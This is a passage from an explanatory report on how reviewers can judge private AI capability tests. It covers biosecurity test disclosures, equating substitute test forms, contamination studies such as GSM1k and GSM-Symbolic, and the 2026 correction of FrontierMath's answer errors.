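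SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have warned readers about it. But the case shows that a reviewer needs to know the answer format and its likely effect, as well as the test's name, because two scores on "the VCT" may not be comparable.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. Reed and colleagues added published experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. On the VCT, though, the experts took a harder format than Gemini did, which favors the model. The researchers disclose this mismatch, which a reader could not have spotted from the percentages.

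### How Anthropic described its private tests in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some private tests in far more detail. One comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Neither company has published the sequences, so Anthropic is confident that they were not in the training data.

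A reviewer can learn a lot about this test without seeing the sequences. Each model made eight attempts, with limits of two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Dyno graded the results with the rubric it had used for 57 human participants, who had two to three hours each. Anthropic set one threshold at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the top human score. It describes the test as an early indicator of risk that is not sufficient by itself.

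Anthropic also changed its measures openly. It found that two new measures separated recent models better than the original ones, and it reported them but kept its thresholds on the originals. A company that switched measures without saying so could choose whichever made its model look safer.

The card is less informative about other tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long-form virology tasks, just above a threshold of 0.80, but Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for a detailed description of the tasks. Under STREAM, a card earns no credit for details in another document.

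Anthropic had also updated its version of the VCT and judged that the new version "maintains parity" with the old. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59, so their ranking reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for its risk assessment, and they would not change whether either model passes the experts' average of 0.221, which both far exceed. But they would matter to someone using the test to rank the two models. In stating parity, Anthropic claims that one test can substitute for the other, and that claim needs its own evidence.

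In a third test, a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not work, and it plans to drop the test. Disclosing these weaknesses earns credit under STREAM, but it also means readers should give the score less weight.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. It regards automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for this judgement, and it relied heavily on weaknesses that human testers found. A reviewer can therefore spend less time on small differences in the automated scores and more on how the company chose and used its human testers.

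Anthropic does not mention STREAM or publish a third-party statement in the card's chemical and biological section. Outside firms helped build and grade several of the tests, but readers learn about those firms' work and views from Anthropic's own account.

### What a third-party statement can add

Anthropic has let an outside body publish conclusions based on withheld material in another field. In a February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It gave METR non-public material for a review, and METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

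METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of the review, each with an appendix on how METR had worked and how the versions differed. A reader who cannot see the underlying material can therefore learn who saw it, how they reviewed it and what they concluded. The published disagreement also shows that such a review can be more than an endorsement. But this review concerned automated research, so it cannot supply the details missing from Anthropic's descriptions of its biology tests.

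A statement under STREAM has to cover the specific details that the company withheld. For instance, Reed and colleagues suggest that if a company withholds its prompts, an outside body could examine them and state publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice. That would support the claim about test conditions, but not the correctness of the answer key. The value of even a precise statement depends on its author's competence and independence.

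### Other disclosure schemes

STREAM takes people many hours to apply. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check that is broader but shallower. Its website collects public results and shows whether each one comes with enough information to repeat the run, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It gives no grades or pass marks. In plain-language mode, a reader might see a note that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model.

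The collection covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the maximum response length. They also found that, in 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

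The median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields that the researchers looked for, or 10.7%. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the software that gathers such documentation had matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may exist in papers that the software had not processed.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the check doesn't account for sampling error. A private test may never have a second score to compare with the first.

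Ghosh and colleagues count an omitted detail as missing, whatever the reason. STREAM is fairer to an owner with good reasons for secrecy, because a third-party statement can replace the detail.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorts information by who should receive it. The public tier in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* includes the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. It also includes one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. All three of the spring 2025 reports lacked such an example. Trusted outsiders, such as government agencies and selected researchers, also receive detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats. Private datasets normally go only to developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them.

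The Frontier Model Forum and STREAM disagree about how much to publish on elicitation. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks for detailed methods in the public report unless they are sensitive. The Forum would share most of them only with trusted outsiders, though it acknowledges that many experts would make them public. A company could therefore follow its industry's advice and still leave a public reader unable to tell whether it had tested the model properly.

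The Forum also reports that some experts think a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, the details are less likely to help anyone do harm. The case for publishing little beyond the overall level of risk is stronger when a model has crossed a danger threshold.

Canada's innovation department (ISED), which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives more general advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It advises evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and margins of error, and any conflicts of interest. When the test items are too dangerous to publish, evaluators should instead describe how they created and validated them, and perhaps supply synthetic examples.

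In the guidance's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A reviewer can calculate this interval for any test marked right or wrong if the company gives the score and the number of items.

### A worked review

Suppose a model report contains only this invented paragraph about a private test:

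> We tested the model on an internal set of 60 expert-written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored 60%, compared with 70% for PhD-level virologists. An independent biosecurity organization reviewed the test. We conclude that the model is below expert level in this area.

The reviewer can start with the arithmetic. If each question is worth one mark and the company ran the test once, the model got 36 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, calculated as in the Canadian example, runs from about 47% to 71%. The experts' average of 70% falls inside that interval and has its own margin of error. So even if every number in the paragraph is correct, the result doesn't establish that the model is worse than the experts. A question-by-question comparison might establish this, if the experts took the same test.

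The reviewer should next ask which errors would favour the company's conclusion. The company says that the model lacks an ability, so the reviewer should look for anything that could have lowered the score, such as poor prompts, missing tools or active safeguards. If the model refused nine questions and the company marked them wrong, the model answered 36 of the other 51 correctly, or 71%, which is about the same as the experts.

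Contamination would instead strengthen the company's case, because the model's real ability would probably be lower than 60%. If the company were advertising 60% as an achievement, the reviewer would worry first about contamination and about whether the company had picked its best run.

The sentence about an independent organization adds almost nothing. It comes from the company, not a third party, and the company does not name the reviewer or disclose what the reviewer saw and concluded.

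The reviewer may report that the company measured 60% on its own set of 60 virology questions. The evidence does not yet support the conclusion that the model is below expert level, still less that it is safe to release. These questions should go back to the company, starting with those most likely to change its conclusion:

1. Which version of the model did you test, were its safeguards on, and how many questions did it refuse?
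2. What prompts, tools, attempts and token budget did you give it, and did the score rise when you gave it more?
3. Did the model choose one answer, choose every correct answer or write its own? Who or what marked the answers, and how well did those marks agree with experts' marks?
4. How many virologists took the test, did they answer the same questions in the same format, and what time and resources did they have?
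5. Is 60% an average, a best score or a single run, and what were the scores of all the other runs?
6. What score would have led you to the opposite conclusion, and did you record it anywhere before the run?
7. Who wrote and checked the answers, when did you last change the questions, and who has seen them?
8. Which organization reviewed the test, what did you show it, and will it publish its conclusions?
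9. Will you publish one question, with any dangerous details blacked out, and tell readers how hard it is compared with the rest?

The company can answer all of these questions without releasing the test. SecureBio, for example, checks for exposure by keeping holdout sets that it shares with nobody and regularly comparing models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. A company with a similar arrangement could publish both sets of scores. If the company answers the last question with an example written for the purpose, the reviewer should also ask for evidence that the example is as hard as the real questions.

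## How can substitute tasks be shown to be equivalent?

Readers can learn about a hidden test from substitute tasks only if the two sets match. Owners make three kinds of substitute. Some write new items to match an old set, often because the old one has leaked. Others turn existing items into templates and use a program to fill in new names and numbers. In fields like biology, an owner may replace a dangerous task with a harmless one, for example by using an ordinary soil bacterium instead of a pathogen.

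### What exam designers mean by equivalent

Exam boards have long faced this problem, because they write new versions of an exam, called forms, for different sittings. Kolen (1988) gives the example of two students with different scores. If the higher-scoring student took an easier form, the scores alone do not show who achieved more.

The National Academies Press *Glossary* distinguishes three degrees of similarity between test forms. Parallel forms have equal average scores, equal standard deviations (how widely the scores spread) and equal correlations with other measures for every group of test-takers. Equivalent forms differ in these statistics, but the tester corrects for the differences when converting raw marks into final scores. Comparable forms have very similar content, but nobody has shown how similar they are statistically. A developer that says only that its sample questions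 resemble the hidden ones is claiming, at most, that the two sets are comparable forms.

Each condition for parallel forms detects a different fault. Two forms can have the same average score while one separates strong from weak test-takers much better, which would show up in their standard deviations. They can also match in average and spread while one mostly tests reading and the other arithmetic, but then only the first would correlate well with a separate reading test. Gulliksen adds that even good parallel forms differ slightly in any one sample, so testers need a statistical test to tell whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

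By this standard, ARC Prize's 3-point tolerance is a limited check, because it compares one model's average score on public puzzles with its average on hidden ones. The comparison of GIM's public and private items is more informative because it includes a correlation across many models.

### Equating two forms

If two forms have the same kind of content but differ in difficulty, testers can correct for this by equating, a statistical adjustment that puts both sets of scores on one scale. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists several ways to collect the data. In the simplest, one group takes both forms. Suppose a test's owner runs five models on a hidden original and on a substitute, with these invented results:

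| Model | Original (%) | Substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 |
| B | 50 | 46 |
| C | 60 | 48 |
| D | 70 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 64 |
| Mean | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 11.3 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.975, but the substitute is harder and spreads the models less widely. Linear equating shifts and stretches the substitute scores until their mean and standard deviation match the original's:

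equated score = 60 + (14.1 / 11.3) × (substitute score − 50) = 60 + 1.25 × (substitute score − 50).

A sixth model is tested only on the substitute and scores 58%. Its equated score is 60 + 1.25 × 8 = 70%, the same as model D's. A reader who compared the raw 58% with the original scores would have ranked the sixth model below model C.

Five models are far too few for a precise conversion between two versions of a test, and two are useless for it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ranked in opposite orders on Anthropic's old and new versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but those four scores couldn't show whether the versions were equivalent. AI testers have one advantage over exam boards, which is that a model can take both versions without getting tired or remembering the first, provided nobody trains it on the items in between.

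If the models that took the original are no longer available, the tester can include some of the same items in both tests. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, calls these shared items an anchor test and explains that they measure how much the two groups differ in ability. Suppose the older models averaged 60% on the original and 50% on the shared items, while the newer models averaged 60% on the substitute and 65% on the shared items. The newer models are evidently stronger, so the substitute must be harder than the original.

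This reasoning fails if the shared items have leaked. The newer models would then look stronger than they are, and the tester would wrongly conclude that their form was harder and raise their scores. A similar error can occur when every model takes both forms. If all five models in the table had trained on the original items and gained 10 points each, the formula would count those 10 points as a difference in difficulty. Testers therefore have to work out why scores differ before equating them.

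### ImageNetV2: a careful copy that came out harder

Computer vision researchers faced this problem with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs they had used to test models for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object, and kept 10,000.

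Model accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original photographs dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. In the equation below, *A* is a model's accuracy, *S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ are the wider populations of photographs from which they came:

*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S*′) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D*′)] + [*A*(*D*′) − *A*(*S*′)].

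The first bracket is the advantage a model gets from being fitted to the old test, through contamination or repeated tuning. The second is the extra difficulty of the new photographs, and the third is chance. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way. But we can't tell from a single model's drop how much of the rest comes from fitting and how much from difficulty.

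Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old photographs, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones. Instead, the better and generally later models lost slightly less, with new accuracy roughly equal to 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points. The models also stayed in almost the same order. This pattern suggests that the new photographs were harder, although every model could also have overfitted equally.

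The researchers also built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only how they used the workers' choices. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as showing the object. ImageNetV2 had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original's 0.71, but average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original. Of the two other sets, the one with an average selection frequency of 0.85 had accuracy 3.2 points lower than the original, and the one with 0.93 had accuracy 2.1 points higher. The photographs in all three sets were correctly labelled, yet the choice of set changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

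It was still unclear why ImageNetV2 was harder than the original when their selection frequencies matched. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the extra difficulty to the matching. They compare it to having two piles of coins, one that always land heads and one that are fair. Somebody flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. These appear to match the trick coins, but on later flips they will land heads about half the time.

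Much the same happened with the photographs. The pool from Flickr contained many unclear ones, and Recht and colleagues had ratings from only about ten workers for each. Some unclear photographs got high ratings by luck and entered the copy as matches for clear ones. Engstrom and colleagues showed every photograph in the copy, and a sample of the originals, to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the copy. They estimated that this mismatch caused 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop, leaving 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) for other causes.

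In their simplified model, the error shrinks as *n*, the number of workers per photograph, grows. The share of the copy that behaves as if nobody had matched it is (α + β) / (*n* + α + β), where α and β describe the quality of the pool. With α = β = 2, as in their illustration, 4/14 (29%) of the copy is effectively unmatched with ten workers, compared with 4/44 (9%) with forty.

Owners of AI tests can make the same mistake if they pick substitute items because a few pilot testers found them as hard as the originals. If the candidate items are generally easier than the originals, the chosen ones will probably turn out easier than they seemed in the pilot. Owners can correct for this by measuring the chosen items again with new testers.

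Owners can avoid the matching problem by planning ahead. Recht and colleagues note that the ideal comparison would involve collecting one large set of items, splitting it at random, and hiding one half for several years. The halves would then differ only by chance. If the full set had 1,000 items and a model got half of them right, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the two halves would be about 3.2 percentage points.

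### GSM1k: people and older models as a yardstick

GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that developers once routinely used to compare language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a private counterpart, GSM1k, which Scale AI paid people to write without a language model's help. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write new ones with a given number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

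This check and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. Since models tend to struggle with larger numbers, the team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

Zhang and colleagues used people to check whether GSM1k and GSM8k were alike. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and asked which was the odd one out. The participants were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests the GSM1k problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

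The timed test is only a rough guide because it had so few participants. If the reported standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11 describe the spread between participants, and the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 of a problem. The new set could therefore be harder, with people solving up to about half a problem fewer in 15 minutes.

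The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have seen GSM8k because their training data predates its release in 2021. Both models did about equally well on the two sets. In principle this is an excellent check, because any drop in a clean model's score must come from difficulty or chance. But models this old solve very few such problems, and a model that fails nearly everything on both sets can't show which is harder. For a test of difficult biology or programming, there may be no model that is both clean and able to answer enough questions.

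Some newer models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version. The leading models of the time showed little difference, and several Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. If GSM1k were harder, the clean and leading models should have scored lower on it too. But harder problems can lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's, so Zhang and colleagues also compared models that had similar GSM8k scores.

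The drops do not prove that the affected models had trained on GSM8k's test items. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of those items, which is a sign of memorization, and found a correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of memorization. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their published training data contained a few GSM8k problems. The drops may also have occurred because developers trained on similar problems or kept whichever version of a model did best on GSM8k. A well-matched new set can therefore show that an old score is inflated without showing why.

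A model with an inflated score can still have some of the ability being tested. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse on the new set but solved more than half of it.

### Variants made from templates

Writing 1,205 new problems by hand is slow. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster approach from Apple, which turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A program can change the prices and times and compute the new answer with the same formula.

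This gave the researchers 50 versions of a 100-problem test, and they ran 25 models on them. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the versions were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its best and worst scores across 50 versions would typically differ by about 18 points.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. Scores also fell more when they changed the numbers than when they changed only the names. This fits with models having memorized the original problems, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

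Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Because fifty variants of one problem are not independent of each other, their analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range did not increase significantly.

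To measure the effect of larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, so each extra digit adds about one to the total. After they adjusted for this total, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2, one of the eight, did significantly worse on the variants when it answered in ordinary language but not when it wrote a short program to do the sums, so its trouble was probably with arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers found was that the models relied on patterns learned in training.

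These results do not rule out a real drop for the other 12 models, because with only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points could easily miss the threshold for significance. The retest also covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It does show that a template can change the difficulty while keeping the wording and method the same, so the owner of a template-based substitute should publish the range of values in both sets.

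In some variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed more than the numbers by adding irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*GSM-Symbolic* attributes such failures to a lack of genuine reasoning, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a retest that suggests the cause is ambiguous questions. Apple had not released these altered problems, so the retest used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added detail was irrelevant. For example, it rejected a remark that an item had been on sale at a different price the month before, because a reasonable person might think it mattered. On the full set, scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped sharply, as they had in the original tests.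 On the 117 problems that passed the check, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The filter could have biased the result, since an AI judge may be more likely to approve details that AI models find easy to ignore. A second AI judge would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, so the two often disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. But under either judge, the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Human solvers would be a better check. If many careful people also subtract the small kiwis, the variant is a different question from the original.

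### Tests rebuilt from new papers

A test's owner can also keep replacing the whole test with new material. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe ArxivRollBench, which they plan to rebuild every six months from papers newly posted on arXiv, a site where scientists share their work. A program turns a passage from each paper into multiple-choice tasks that require the model to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the sentence that comes next. After testing the models, the researchers publish the tasks and stop using them.

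Building each edition of a test from new papers deals well with contamination, and anyone can inspect the old tasks afterwards. But each edition must be as hard as the last, or a model's score might rise only because the papers were easier. Liang and colleagues made 32 versions of one such test from the same set of papers, and the standard deviation of Llama3-8B's scores was below one point, so the program's random choices matter little. The experiment doesn't show that tests made from different papers are equally hard. Running the same few unchanged models on each new edition would help to show that, provided their training ended before any of the papers appeared.

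The researchers go further and use the new tests to estimate how much models' scores on public tests are inflated. For a public test and a private one in the same field, with scores *p* and *c*, the central part of their measure is

2 × (*p* − *c*) / (*p* + *c*).

A model with 80% on a public mathematics test and 40% on the private one would get 2 × 40 / 120 = 0.67. A model that had never seen the public test could also get 0.67, because solving mathematics problems and ordering sentences from a mathematics paper are different skills, and the tests may differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. The measure can show that one model has an unusually large gap compared with others, which is a reason to investigate further, but not how much of any gap is due to cheating.

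Liang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with Chatbot Arena as evidence that their tasks measure real ability. But sentence ordering and user votes are not parallel forms of the same test. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so two tests can rank a broad range of models in a similar order without measuring the same thing. This matters when an owner offers a correlation as evidence that a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one.

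### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks

A developer may want to show that a model can't help with a dangerous experiment, but not want to publish the experiment or even let outside testers run it. A harmless substitute task makes this possible only if the model's performance on the substitute predicts its performance on the real task.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* gives an example of such stand-ins, though for searching training data rather than testing a model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with the research group EleutherAI to show that an outsider could search a private training set for dangerous biological knowledge. They searched for three relatively benign agents in place of dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the common respiratory virus RSV.

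The search found 79% of the relevant documents for *subtilis*, 60% for RSV and 57% for influenza. The share of its results that were relevant varied even more, at 79%, 11% and 21%. OpenMined suggests that *subtilis* was easier to find because people write its name in fewer ways. Even for a simple keyword search, the choice of stand-in made a large difference. OpenMined presented the project as a demonstration of the method and reported no matching search for a dangerous pathogen, so readers can't tell which of the three stand-ins would best predict the results of such a search.

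A reviewer first needs a mapping from the real task to the harmless stand-in used to test the model. The mapping should list the knowledge and skills the real task requires and explain where the stand-in tests each one. Suppose the real task is to work out why an experiment with a dangerous virus failed, and the stand-in uses a virus that infects only bacteria. The stand-in may be a good test of reading the results and planning the next experiment, but it does not test knowledge of the dangerous virus.

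The reviewer also needs evidence that scores on the two tasks rise and fall together, and they might not for several reasons. There may be much more scientific literature on the harmless organism. A model may refuse the real task but answer the stand-in, so testers who want to measure ability should keep refusals from affecting either score. If the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, the stand-in could overstate what the model can do. The opposite error is more worrying, because a model trained on specialist material about the dangerous organism could look harmless on the stand-in.

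Someone has to run several models on both sets of tasks under the same conditions to provide this evidence. The owner could then publish each model's pair of scores without publishing the dangerous tasks. A high correlation is not enough, as the comparison with Chatbot Arena showed. Among models of similar overall strength, the stand-in should predict scores on the real task better than an ordinary biology test does. If the owner has set a danger threshold for the real task, the results should also show which stand-in score corresponds to it.

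Finally, someone allowed to see both sets of tasks has to check the mapping and the scores. This could be a government AI institute or a specialist biosecurity group, which could report its findings in the kind of third-party statement that STREAM accepts for withheld details. The statement should give the version of each test, the models compared and the size of the largest mismatch. The reviewers would need to repeat the comparison when a developer changes how it trains or filters its models, since a substitute that worked for earlier models may not work for new ones.

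## How are errors found in tasks the public cannot see?

Anyone allowed to read a hidden test can also check the third of the seven claims, that its answers are right. In June 2026 the owner of FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics benchmark, announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The first version had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level ones in Tier 4. Epoch published only 12 of them. A model submits a short program that returns a number or formula, and grading software compares the result with the official answer. A mistake in the problem, the official answer or the software can make a correct solution fail.

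Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the known, uncorrected errors at 2%. In January 2026 Epoch fixed one public problem and two hidden ones, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One hidden problem had a grading fault, so Epoch regraded the models' earlier submissions and found that five of the submissions had been correct. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it.

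On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, the changes affected 147 of the 350 problems.

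Epoch does not explain in its notices who checked the flags, whether they solved the problems from scratch, or how many flags they rejected. The final share of faulty problems was higher than the third of problems flagged in May, so a person or model found more faults after that notice.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Scores published before and after the correction show the size of the rise. For version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and GPT-5.5's score from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. For version 2, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores come from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, and GPT-5.5's from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

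| Model and tier | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | about 75% |

The corrections alone could explain the rise on Tiers 1–3, where only 172 of the 300 problems (57.3%) needed no change. If models could never score on a faulty problem, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the uncorrected set would mean it had solved 0.50 / 0.573 = 87% of the sound problems, slightly more than its 82.5% on version 2. Its score would already have been close to the maximum possible, 57.3%, but people without access to the problems could not have known this.

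The two models in the table did change places on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had led by about one problem out of 48, and GPT-5.5 then led by about seven out of 41. With so few problems, even the seven-problem gap could be due to chance.

Version 1 therefore ranked models by mathematical ability fairly well but was a very poor measure of how good each one was. Mismeasuring ability is the dangerous mistake in a safety test, because if a private biology test had as many wrong answers in its key, every capable model would look safer than it is.

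### Would publishing the problems have helped?

Secrecy seems to delay the discovery of errors. When a model gives an unexpected answer to a public problem, anyone can check whether the model's answer or the official one is correct. For a hidden FrontierMath problem, only Epoch could do this, along with OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to much of it. Some of the problems date from November 2024, so errors in them may have lasted 18 months.

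But errors survived in the public problems too. Several models answered 281718171540 to one of them, which was correct for the problem as printed. Epoch had misstated the problem, and fixed it only in January 2026, when it also fixed the two hidden ones. If the public problems had been as faulty as the rest, about five of the 12 would have contained errors, yet the version 1 changelog records only this one. At that error rate, 12 problems would contain at most one error only about 1.4% of the time. Either Epoch chose cleaner problems to publish, or the public missed most of the errors.

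Omni-MATH, an open set of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions, had many flaws even though anyone could inspect it. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a mathematician went through every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary marking. Some of the tagged problems referred to a missing picture, and others asked for a proof although the answer key contained only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". Many of the edits only repaired formatting, so the totals are not comparable with Epoch's count of critical errors.

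The audit did not check the official answers, and some of the wrong ones were found by accident. Ballon and colleagues had two AI judges mark GPT-5's answers to the cleaned problems. The judges disagreed on 338 of them, and two mathematicians examined a random 100 of those. In 14 cases the test was at fault, with 11 official answers wrong or incomplete and three problems badly posed. At that rate, about 47 of the 338 disagreements would involve faulty problems, and there may be more among the answers the judges agreed on.

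One of these problems asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The official answer is (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers every solution. One judge, GPT-5 mini, followed its instructions to trust the official answer and marked the formula wrong.

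Publishing a test lets outsiders find errors in its tasks, but only if someone works through them. The owner of a private test can get much of the same benefit by paying a few capable people to work through the tasks.

### How many items an outsider has to read

Outside experts can read a random sample of the items after agreeing to keep them confidential. At FrontierMath's error rate of 42%, a sample of five would include at least one faulty item about 93% of the time (1 − 0.58⁵).

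Showing that a test is good requires reading more items. If 10% of a large set were faulty, the chance that 30 random items would all be sound is only about 4% (0.90³⁰). A reviewer who finds no faults in 30 items can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. If three of the 30 are faulty, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 26%.

In *TRUCE*, a paper mainly about running secret tests on secret models, Rajore and colleagues propose a stricter version. The auditor picks 100 item numbers at random, the owner hands over those items, and the set passes only if every one is good. If more than 5% of the set's items were faulty, it would pass with a probability of at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The drawback is that the auditor sees 100 items, which is more than a quarter of FrontierMath and three times the number of questions in Anthropic's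 bioweapons test.

Small tests need less reading because each question an expert clears is a larger share of the whole. If experts checked 30 questions in a 60-question test and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that at most four of the remaining 30 were faulty.

The auditor, not the owner, has to choose the sample. The owner could still cheat by repairing a bad item once the auditor asks for it. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues have the owner give the auditor a commitment to each item, a short code that locks in its contents, before learning which items the auditor wants. A dishonest owner could also show the auditor a good set and test models on a bad one, so their proposal requires proof that the audited items are the ones used in the test.

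### Reviewers must be able to recognize an error

All this arithmetic assumes that a reviewer who reads a faulty item will notice the fault, which is a strong assumption for research mathematics. If a share *e* of the items is faulty and reviewers recognize a share *d* of the faults, the chance that *n* random items appear clean is

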